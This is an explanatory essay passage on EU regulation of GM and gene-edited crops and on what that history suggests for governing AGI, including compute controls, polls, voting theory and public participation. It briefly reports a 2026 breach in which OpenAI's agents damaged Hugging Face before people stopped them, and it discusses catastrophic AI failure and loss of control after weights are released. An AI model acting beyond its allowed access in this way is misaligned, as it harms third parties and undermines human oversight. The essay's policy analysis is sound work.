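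These three exporters brought a case against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. WTO rules let members restrict food imports for health reasons but require them to assess the risk and to process applications without undue delay. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay, both by halting approvals and by how it handled 24 of the 27 products in dispute. The panel also ruled against bans by six member states because the bans were not based on a proper risk assessment. It would not apply the Cartagena Protocol, since the exporters had not joined it. The panel did not say whether GM food was safe or condemn the EU's approval system.

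The ruling had little effect on what Europeans grew. The WTO could rule that a refusal was unlawful, but it had no power to make European farmers plant the crops or shops sell the food. The EU had already resumed approvals, mostly for imports, and several countries kept their bans. When the Commission tried to make some of them lift the bans, a large majority of the other governments voted against the move. Canada and Argentina later settled, and the United States never imposed the trade penalties it could have sought.

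A 2015 EU law allowed member states to ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons other than safety, including farm policy, land use and social or economic effects. By October of that year, 17 of the 28 member states had opted out for their whole territory. Belgium opted out for Wallonia, and the United Kingdom for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies concerned did not object. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal.

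### Is the food safe?

There is strong evidence that approved GM foods are as safe as other foods. Marchant and colleagues cite three reports by the US National Research Council, from 2000, 2002 and 2004, which concluded that genetic engineering brings no new kind of risk compared with other breeding methods. In 2001 the EU's own reviewers wrote that more precise methods and closer scrutiny probably made GM foods even safer than conventional ones. The most thorough review, by the US National Academies in 2016, drew on about 900 publications and found no substantiated difference in health risk between GM crops on the market and conventional ones.

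The major scientific bodies agree that today's GM crops are safe to eat, though a few hundred scientists and others signed a statement in 2015 denying that there is any consensus. The signatories are right that a finding about today's crops does not settle the safety of every future one. The general public does not share the scientific bodies' view. In surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88 percent of members of a large American scientific association thought GM foods safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults.

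### What refusal cost

Europeans themselves probably gave up only modest gains by refusing GM crops. The economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had on average raised yields by 22 percent and farmers' profits by 68 percent, while reducing pesticide use by 37 percent. The gains were larger in poorer countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control insects. But the US National Academies found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster than before. Weeds have also evolved resistance to the main weedkiller used with the crops, a problem that Europe's farmers mostly avoided.

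Refusal did more damage to research. A 2003 study for the European Commission found that applications for GM field trials had fallen by 76 percent since 1998, and that 39 percent of the organisations surveyed had cancelled projects. In 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

Small firms and public laboratories also struggle to pay for approvals. According to a 2011 survey for the industry, bringing a new GM trait to market cost about $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. The industry has an interest in making regulation look expensive, but even a much smaller bill would stop most universities. Strict rules therefore mostly favour the large companies that many opponents of GM crops dislike. Public researchers have occasionally succeeded, as in the 1990s, when a team at Cornell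 University and the University of Hawaii helped save Hawaii's papaya farms with a virus-resistant GM papaya.

The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, scientists in Switzerland and Germany, announced in 2000 that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Lack of vitamin A causes blindness and death among young children in poor countries. The rice was a humanitarian project whose seed was meant to cost poor farmers no more than ordinary seed, so most objections to corporate control do not apply to it. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay in introducing the rice had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade in India alone.

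Whether opponents caused the delay is disputed. Campaigners destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013, and regulators moved slowly. But the first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers had to breed the trait into local varieties. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover pointed out in 2016 that early field trials had given disappointing yields. An estimate that assumes the rice was ready in the early 2000s therefore attributes too much of the loss to opponents. Even a small share of such a loss would be very large, and it would have fallen mostly on other people's children.

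In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for growing. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for an insect-resistant aubergine. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace had brought the case under a constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court relied on the precautionary principle, saying that scientists were not yet fully certain about safety. It gave less weight to the harm of going without the rice, which is what critics of strong precaution object to.

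European refusal also influenced poor countries through trade. During a severe food shortage in 2002, Zambia turned down American maize because it might be GM. Its government cited health risks, but also feared that farmers would plant some of the grain and lose export markets in Europe.

### Refusing for reasons other than safety

Defenders of the refusal argue that a democratic public can reject a product without first proving it dangerous. Many people object to the power of seed companies. Buyers of patented GM seed usually sign a contract not to replant any of the harvest. In 2013 the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld Monsanto's patent against an Indiana farmer who had grown its soya without a licence. Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018, and four companies now sell roughly half of the world's commercial seed.

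Marchant and colleagues describe how the FDA and American courts refused to give any weight to ethical and social concerns about GM food. When the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms in 1980, it left the wider question to Congress as "a matter of high policy". Yet in one poll, 63 percent of Americans wanted regulators to consider ethics when deciding about GM and cloned animals. Marchant and colleagues see problems with that too, since agencies are staffed by scientists, economists and lawyers, and an agency's moral judgements might change with each new president.

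Corporate power is a good reason to change patent law or break up seed companies, but a weaker reason to ban a breeding method, because companies can also patent or dominate other kinds of seed. European voters, however, were never offered a choice between GM crops on Monsanto's terms and GM crops on better terms. The 2015 law was a reasonable response to this problem because it let elected governments give their real reasons instead of presenting them as doubts about safety.

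### How far the public decided

The case is mixed on the first question, about who decided and for whom. Elected governments imposed the halt and the opt-outs, but only after supermarkets had acted, and supermarkets answer to customers and shareholders. Shoppers who refuse a product do not represent people abroad who might need it. After 2004, EU governments could rarely reach the required majority for or against a new GM import, so the Commission, which voters do not elect directly, usually decided.

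The case does much better on the next two questions. Europeans stopped nearly all cultivation on their territory, though they kept importing GM animal feed, and they bound the companies that stood to profit. In 2013 Monsanto gave up most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU. Refusing was relatively easy because Europe had plenty of food and farmers could still buy conventional seed, so a farmer or country that refused lost little to its rivals. Labels also mattered, because they let shoppers and shops avoid GM food without waiting for a majority to agree.

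### A revision that also removed a label

Europe has since adopted new rules for plants made with newer techniques, including CRISPR gene editing. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that these plants fell under the GM law of 2001, though many contain no DNA from other species. The European Commission proposed the new rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026, to apply from 17 July 2028. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the law's two categories of plants from these new genomic techniques (NGTs).

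| | NGT-1 | NGT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Few and simple enough to have come from conventional breeding | More extensive or complex |
| Risk assessment and authorisation | No, only a check that the plant qualifies | Yes |
| Label on seed | Yes | Yes |
| Label on food | No | Yes |
| Can a country ban cultivation? | No | Yes |
| Allowed in organic farming? | No | No |

Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide cannot count as NGT-1. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* reports that Parliament asked for this exclusion. The exclusion suggests that legislators were considering what kind of farming they wanted as well as safety. The older kind of GM crop stays under the old rules.

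The new law looks like a proper revision in several respects. Interia's *Nie wiemy, jaki to może mieć wpływ na ludzi* notes that the EU's food safety authority and a number of national academies had concluded that NGT-1 plants pose no greater risk than conventional ones. The Commission held public consultations, and elected legislators spent nearly three years on the proposal. In TASR's *Šľachtitelia vyzývajú vládu, aby pripravila kvalitnú implementáciu NGT*, Slovakia's plant breeders make this argument against their own government, which is suing to overturn the law.

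Opponents say the law takes control away from the public. The organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) says shoppers will no longer be able to tell whether food comes from the new techniques. Eight companies and four farming associations have also asked the EU's General Court to annul the law. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, told taz (*Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*) that counting changes to DNA is misleading because a small change can have a large effect on a plant. He also expects pollen from NGT-1 crops to spread until farms can no longer guarantee that their produce is GM-free. His point about small changes is scientifically sound, though it applies to conventional breeding too. The spread of pollen is a serious worry for these businesses, and lawmakers partly conceded this by tolerating unavoidable traces in organic food.

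Both sides are partly right. The institutions that made the original rules revised them openly, with much more evidence than they had in 1990. But they justified dropping the food label on safety grounds, when many people wanted labels for other reasons. Refusal in Europe began with shoppers and supermarkets, who will find it much harder to refuse NGT-1 products without a label on food. A label would have cost companies some sales, but it would have preserved the choice to refuse without stopping anyone from growing or eating the new crops.

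England had already created a simpler route to market for plants and animals whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding. It did so through the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023, and the rules for plants took effect in November 2025. The first approvals went to a barley, a potato and a tomato rich in provitamin D3, all from research institutes, according to Mondaq's *Gene-edited "Sunshine" Tomato Receives First Marketing Approval In England*. This suggests that lighter rules help public research. However, a judge ruled against ministers in a case that could force changes to the rules. The court was due to consider remedies in November, according to Case (2026) in *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing*.

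On 20 November 2026 Britain and the EU agreed on a food trade deal under which Britain will follow EU food law. The EU's NGT rules will apply throughout Great Britain from July 2028, and the government will revoke England's own system for precision-bred crops in October 2029, according to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026). The change also affects Scotland and Wales, which do not currently allow farmers to grow these crops, as Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) confirms. Ridley regards the deal as a surrender to slower and more limited rules. Supporters point to cheaper trade, and FarmingUK's *UK-EU food deal risks putting British farming in a regulatory 'straitjacket'* reports that the government expects an early say in new EU rules. But Britain will have no vote on them, so British voters who want stricter or looser rules for gene-edited crops will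 have less power to get them.

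## What carries over to AGI, and what does not

Europeans could refuse GM crops because they had plenty of other food, and governments could ban heritable editing because few people wanted it. By contrast, powerful companies and governments badly want AGI. But building it takes scarce equipment that is hard to hide, which was never true of nanoparticles or gene editing. People disagree about whether AGI already exists, so the last column of the table describes the most capable AI models of late 2026 and the companies that build them.

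| | Nanotechnology | Heritable editing | GM crops | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable developers | Thousands of laboratories and companies, for materials | Many laboratories and clinics, few of them willing | A few large seed companies and some public laboratories | A handful of companies, with others months behind |
| Physical inputs to watch | Mostly ordinary chemicals and equipment | Human embryos and fertility clinics | Seed and fields | Advanced chips, large data centres and their power supply |
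| Money committed | US federal research of $960 million in 2004 | A few small start-ups | Roughly $136 million per new trait | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Military value | Some, mostly in materials | None proven | Very little | Possibly very large |
| Speed of change | Years | Years | Years for each new crop | Months |
| Can people undo a failure? | They can withdraw a product but not collect its particles | Not for the child, though an edit spreads only by descent | Mostly, though pollen can spread genes | Perhaps not, once a model is out of its developer's hands |
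| Ease of copying | Needs manufacturing skill | Needs embryos and a clinic each time | Seed multiplies, but slowly and in the open | Very easy for anyone who has the file |
| Visibility of a violation | Low without laboratory tests | Low until someone announces a birth | High for older GM crops, low for some gene-edited ones | High for a new data centre, low for what runs inside it |

### Few developers and scarce chips

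Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, so a government would have only a few organisations to check if it wanted to know who could train one. The chip supply is even more concentrated than the AI industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips.

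Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied several cases of technological restraint, argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread. Innovation needs skilled people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and few countries have all of these. Copying is easier because the designs already exist and the benefits are clear. If he is right, the best time to restrict a dangerous model is before anyone has trained it.

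Controls on chips are much less useful once a model has been trained. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train.

### Money, secrecy and single failures

Nobody has the leverage over the leading AI companies that the NIH had over gene-splicing laboratories as their main funder. The money investors have already committed also gives many people a reason to resist a halt.

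Customers also have less power over AI than they had over GM food. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, explains why refusing to use a technology can also hold back its development. In the early years of nuclear power, each doubling of total capacity cut construction costs by a constant fraction. When opposition and regulation slowed construction from about 1970, builders had fewer chances to learn, and costs stopped falling in this way. This effect may not apply to AI, because a company can use a model in its own research without selling it, as Anthropic has done.

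Governments are reluctant to hold back on technologies with military value, but it is uncertain how much AGI would add to military power. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is sceptical of claims that AGI would give one country a decisive advantage. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to existing military power much as earlier non-weapon innovations did. But governments may race to develop AGI even if these sceptics are right, because they act on what they believe about their rivals.

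Cheating is also harder to spot than the size of data centres suggests. AI Impacts points out that building a nuclear power station soon becomes obvious, but a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

The most important difference may be how many failures society can afford. The risks of most technologies grow with the amount in use, so two nuclear power stations produce about twice as much waste as one. With AI, a single powerful system might endanger everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance per year of a catastrophic failure, independently of one another. The chance of getting through ten years without one is

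0.99^(5 × 10) ≈ 61 percent.

With 50 developers, it is less than 1 percent. The 1 percent is only an illustration, but it shows why a compliance record that would be excellent for food safety could be disastrous for AGI, and why it matters that there are still so few developers.

### RAND's four analogues

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He wrote the study for RAND, an American research organisation, and chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to borrow from them. He concluded that none of them fits AI as a whole, and that the best model depends on how AI develops:

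- If AI is very dangerous and takes a lot of money and equipment that inspectors can watch, parts of the nuclear system could work, including an international agency.
- If it poses little risk, governments could leave most rules to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, trusted scientific institutions could help developers agree on norms, as they did for genetic engineering.

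The history of encryption mostly shows how controls on a technology can fail. The US government tried to restrict exports of encryption software, but the knowledge spread anyway, and free-speech law made the controls legally doubtful. Vermeer therefore advises policymakers to be wary of any system that relies heavily on controlling software or model weights.

AI now fits two of his scenarios at once. The most capable models are expensive to train, which favours nuclear-style inspection, but a published model is easy to copy, which makes it more like encryption. A workable system would probably have to focus on training and on the decision to release a model.

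Vermeer also thinks a moratorium is unlikely to succeed unless people agree about the risks. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but AI companies and many of the letter's signers promptly ignored it. He acknowledges that an incident that made catastrophic risks obvious to the public might change this.

His treatment of genetic engineering is too optimistic in one respect. He classes it as having no military use, after deliberately setting biological weapons aside. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus while their government was secretly building a huge biological weapons programme that would use the same techniques. The scientists' norms did not restrain a state that saw a military advantage, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to govern AGI mainly through professional norms.

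### Technologies that societies declined

Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if people fear someone will build a machine that destroys humanity, they should at least consider trying to stop it from being built. AI Impacts, where she worked, looked for counterexamples to the common reply that nobody ever turns down a valuable technology. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms to others.

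The group investigated three cases:

- Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
- Many countries have blocked or restricted nuclear power, some at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
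- Vaccine developers could have infected volunteers with covid deliberately to test vaccines faster. This might have saved more than a month and many thousands of lives, but no such trial took place until regulators had already approved several vaccines.

These cases show that social norms can be very powerful, especially when regulations back them up. They also suggest that a few respected scientists can have a lot of influence while a field is small. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Such a taboo would be hard to establish in AI research because the field is so large.

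Another lesson is that regulators tend to refuse approval, because they get the blame if they approve something harmful but little credit if they approve something useful. That makes them good at restraint, even when restraint causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Did restraint work, or was there nothing to restrain?

A list of technologies that nobody pursued can make restraint look more effective than it was, because some of them would have failed anyway. AI Impacts calls a version of this problem the biggest reason to doubt its own conclusion. Society as a whole would gain from cooler summers or earlier vaccines, but it is unclear who could have collected the money, so the real financial incentive may have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion.

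AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists nanotechnology, human genetic engineering and GM crops as further possible cases that AI Impacts had not investigated. Their histories are only modest evidence of restraint. Most chemists thought Drexler's assemblers would not work, and few couples need heritable editing. GM crops are the strongest example, because large companies had a finished product and wanted to sell it. But the supermarkets that refused it gave up very little, and the companies that lost money had not chosen to hold back.

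Selection can also hide successful restraint, because a decision not to start a project leaves few records and historians probably miss some cases. But none of the known cases combines the profits, military interest and ease of copying found in AI. They show that societies can stop a profitable product, but not whether they can stop one that so many powerful actors want.

### The case that AGI is exceptional

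The usual way of correcting a technology's harms works only if the technology stays roughly the same while people notice a harm and persuade a government to act. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will change too quickly for this. They expect recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and eventually produce models so capable that today's assumptions about what AI cannot do no longer hold. If they are right, people might get only one chance to set limits on AI, before seeing the harm those limits are meant to prevent.

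The journalist Derek Thompson makes a less drastic argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepts that AI's economic effects have so far been fairly ordinary, but he worries that models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee, in areas such as hacking and biology. He thinks this could justify extraordinary measures, including bans on releasing some products.

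Believing that AI is exceptional does not settle what to do about it. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI need not resemble past technologies just because its effects arrive gradually. But its author wants the West to keep control of AI's direction and not to slow AI's defensive uses.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates inventing a method, making products from it, the early adoption of those products, and the slow adaptation of organisations and habits. A better language model is only the first step. A hospital still has to find a reliable product, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators, and each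 step gives people a chance to notice problems.

Criminals can skip most of these steps, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. To deal with misuse, they rely on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. In a May 2026 issue of their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that tools for finding software flaws have outperformed people for years and have been freely available. Attackers and defenders both had them, and defenders often gained more because they knew their own systems better. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA no matter what AI models can explain.

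They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also doubt that such measures would work. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Since openly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, keeping dangerous abilities scarce would require ever tighter restrictions on what people can publish and build. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could then defeat the system.

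The chip supply is a partial answer to this, but it mainly limits who can be first. They admit that their own plan has a weakness too, because resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, and American government has been bad at that.

Other critics think AGI is the wrong thing to govern. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that definitions of AGI describe a system's abilities, but the system's effects depend largely on how people use it. Nobody could therefore be sure that a system was AGI except in retrospect. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). He calls AGI an illusion and rejects three assumptions behind it: that machine intelligence can be general and unlimited, that machines would have human-like drives such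 as self-preservation, and that superior intelligence would bring unlimited physical power.

Many researchers have had similar doubts about AGI as a goal. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* reports a survey in which 77 percent preferred working on AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The survey predates the advances of 2026, but those advances may not have changed researchers' preferences about goals.

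### What happened in 2026

METR's finding that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the best evidence yet for the exceptional view, because a self-improvement loop would begin the same way. But a doubled pace at one company is far short of the runaway process that the AI Futures Project expects.

The Hugging Face breach weakens one part of the argument Kapoor and Narayanan had published two months earlier, their objection to restricting companies for harm that malicious users cause. OpenAI's own agents did the damage, so restricting OpenAI would have meant restricting the party responsible. The breach also weakens Mueller's objection about human-like drives, because agents can get out of control without wanting to survive. But people found the breach and stopped it, so it doesn't show that control is impossible.

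The economic side of the normal view has held up better. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan could still cite average economic growth and American unemployment below 5 percent. They are also right to distrust companies' claims about their own models. That month Google said its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code or the logs. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little help.

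The events of 2026 suggest that AI is spreading through the economy at a fairly ordinary speed, while progress inside the leading companies is fast and hard for outsiders to see. The usual methods of correction may therefore work for many AI products but fail for the models that companies use to build the next generation.

### What AGI governance would have to do

A proposal for governing AGI should still answer the four questions about collective control. The comparison makes them more specific:

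1. Its rules apply when a model crosses a threshold that outsiders can measure, such as training compute or performance on set tasks, without waiting for agreement that AGI has arrived.
2. It covers models that companies are testing or using internally as well as those on sale.
3. Independent inspectors can examine those models and the relevant company data without needing the company's permission.
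4. Someone has the power to stop a dangerous project within days, and regulators can update the rules within months.
5. It binds every developer able to train a frontier model, including those that object and those that governments run.
6. It requires a decision about safety before anyone publishes a model's weights, protects unpublished weights from theft, and prepares society for the day when similar models are widely available.
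7. Rival states can check that the others are keeping to the limits.
8. The people affected have a real say, and whoever holds the controls answers to someone who can remove them.
9. Decision-makers have to count the benefits that a restriction prevents, and lift it if the evidence no longer supports it.

Stopping a project within days leaves no time to consult the public about each case. The public or its representatives could instead decide in advance which conditions would justify a halt, and leave a permanent body to apply them.

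## How a public could decide about AGI

Someone has to set the conditions for halting an AI project before a permanent body can apply them. A legislature is the obvious candidate, but a society can also hold a referendum, convene a citizens' assembly chosen by lot, run an online debate or commission a poll. These methods differ in who takes part, and even more in whether anyone has to act on the result.

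| Method | Who takes part | What it produces | Must anyone obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected representatives | Laws and budgets | Yes, everyone under its laws |
| Referendum | All voters who turn out | An answer to a question someone else wrote | Yes in some countries, no in others |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 50 to 200 people chosen by lot | Recommendations with reasons | Almost never |
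| Online deliberation | Hundreds or thousands, often volunteers | Statements that many participants support | Only if the sponsor has promised to |
| Poll | Usually 1,000 to 2,000 people | Percentages for fixed questions | No |

Referendums have stopped technologies before. In 1978, 50.5 percent of Austrian voters rejected the opening of a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. In 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops, which parliament has extended several times. But a small country could give up either technology on its own without much danger. Voters also knew what they were rejecting, whereas experts can't agree on what counts as AGI. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, doesn't hold national referendums.

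Some legislators already want to restrict AGI by law. A September 2026 report by a committee of the British Parliament, summarised in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, recommended an AI bill whose prohibitions would cover developing very powerful systems such as AGI. The details would be settled after a public consultation. The committee can only recommend legislation, though. An Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is also before Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, but it is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support.

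Citizens' assemblies give people time to learn about a subject but rarely give them any power. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a panel of about 150 people, chosen by lot from all 27 member states, who discussed democracy, AI and social media over three sessions. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission said these would "inform" its work, a weak commitment similar to the one officials made to the nanotechnology juries.

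An assembly has more influence when a binding vote follows. In 2016 and 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion law, and 64 percent of those voting favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. The government then called a referendum, in which 66.4 percent voted to remove the constitutional barrier to abortion. The same sequence could work for AGI. An assembly would propose terms, and a legislature or the voters would decide on them.

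*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European experts on AI policy in mid-2024. Most thought that new ways for citizens to take part were highly desirable but much less likely to happen. When the experts had to rank priorities, they put citizen participation last. One pointed out that participation achieves little until there are institutions it can feed into.

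### When majorities go round in a circle

Even with the right institution, combining people's opinions into one decision can be hard. Suppose 100 voters must choose among letting companies race to AGI, pacing them with strict rules, and banning AGI.

| Group | Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Race | Pace | Ban |
| B | 35 | Pace | Ban | Race |
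| C | 25 | Ban | Race | Pace |

Group C ranks pacing last because it thinks half-measures only help rivals. A majority then prefers race to pace (65 to 35), pace to ban (75 to 25), and ban to race (60 to 40). Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy wins, most voters would have preferred another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

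In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no better way of counting rankings can fully solve it. He considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society, and asked for three further properties:

- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society;
- society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
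- no single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow showed that no rule can do all of this. Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle. Suppose instead that voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Pace gets 110 points, race 105 and ban 85, so pace wins. But if a court then rules a ban unconstitutional, leaving only race and pace, race wins by 65 votes to 35, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

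Public decisions can still be meaningful despite Arrow's theorem, because many combinations of opinion produce consistent majorities. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities do not go in circles if everyone sees the options as points on one line and prefers those nearer their own favourite. Here the line runs from race through pace to ban, and only group C's preferences don't fit it. If a discussion persuaded group C that pacing was at least better than a race, pace would beat race by 60 to 40 and ban by 75 to 25.

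There is some evidence that discussion has this effect. In 2013 Christian List and three colleagues studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people discuss an issue and question experts. Afterwards, more participants ranked the options along a common line. The effect was weaker for prominent issues, which now include AI.

A restricted agenda also removes the circle, but it gives great power to whoever sets it. If a legislature votes first between race and pace, then between the winner and a ban, the ban wins. If it starts with pace against ban, race wins, and if it starts with ban against race, pace wins. Legislators should therefore settle the options and the order of voting before anyone knows how the votes will go, and companies that want to build AGI should not choose either one.

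### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans' majority preferences on AI policy do not currently seem to form a cycle. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026, in which 1,007 likely voters compared three policies for the most advanced AI, two at a time. The first policy required companies to meet safety and security standards, including safeguards against biological weapons and loss of human control. The second barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The third had no AI regulation and held users responsible for anything illegal they did.

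| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | Standards, 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% | 20% |

These majorities form a consistent order, with standards first and no regulation last. The exact margins are less reliable, because respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and the standards option listed protections that few people would oppose. Support for a ban also depended on the alternative. In the same survey, 57 percent preferred banning local data centres to having them without AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban to having them with rules.

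In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until a new regulator is in place and to ban superintelligence permanently. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports that 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that some of the supporters would have preferred mandatory standards if the poll had included that option.

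Other polls also find that Americans want AI to slow down but not stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down unless China slowed down too.

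This caution predates the Hugging Face breach. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, in which 63 percent favoured regulation that actively prevents superintelligence. The polls are good evidence that Americans want more control over AI than they have, but much weaker evidence about which kind of control they would choose after hearing the arguments.

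### Shaping a model or deciding whether to build it

Most attempts to involve the public in AI have been about how a model should behave once a company has decided to build it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose involving the public much earlier. They draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a decision, and identify eight stages where the public could have input.

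| Stage | What the public could decide |
|---|---|
| Authorising a use | Whether to build a system for this purpose, and what standards it must meet |
| Collecting data | Which kinds of data developers may use |
| Labelling data | Which labels to use, and what to do when labellers disagree |
| Choosing a design | How to weigh ability against energy use or ease of explanation |
| Setting objectives | How to balance accuracy, safety, fairness and cost in training |
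| Fine-tuning | Which values the model should follow |
| Approving release | Whether the finished system meets the standards |
| Running the system | Which sources and principles it relies on when answering |

They match several of these decisions with known voting methods. For a numerical limit, they suggest the median, which makes exaggeration less effective. If five people would accept error rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 percent, the median is 3 and the average is 4. If the last person says 50 instead of 10, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

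Bachmann and colleagues also suggest ways to test whether a finished system responds to the public's preferences. Testers could compare its answers with and without people's stated preferences, and count how often stating them leaves people worse off. Equal treatment alone is a poor test, because a system that ignores everyone treats them all equally.

The framework suits a hiring tool better than it suits AGI. It treats each use of a general-purpose system as a separate decision, but a dangerous model could do harm while its developer is still testing it, before anyone has proposed a use. The developer also keeps the final say over the system. Bachmann and colleagues do not settle who counts as a stakeholder, cover monitoring after release, or design an institution that could make a company obey.

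The best-known experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, covered only the fine-tuning stage. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements on a website called Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. The team kept the statements that had support across opinion groups and trained a model on them. The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The public's model did about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias.

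The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less useful. But keeping only widely supported statements leaves out the questions that divide people, which a decision about AGI would have to settle.

Participants in later exercises did not make the final decisions either. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers to contested questions, and compared their judgements with its rules for its models. The judgements mostly matched the rules, and OpenAI chose which differences to act on. In Britain, MHRA (2026), an announcement by the medicines regulator, describes public discussion sessions and 760 responses to a call for evidence on AI in healthcare. Contributors strongly supported continuing to monitor AI systems after hospitals start using them. A national commission will consider their views when it advises on new rules.

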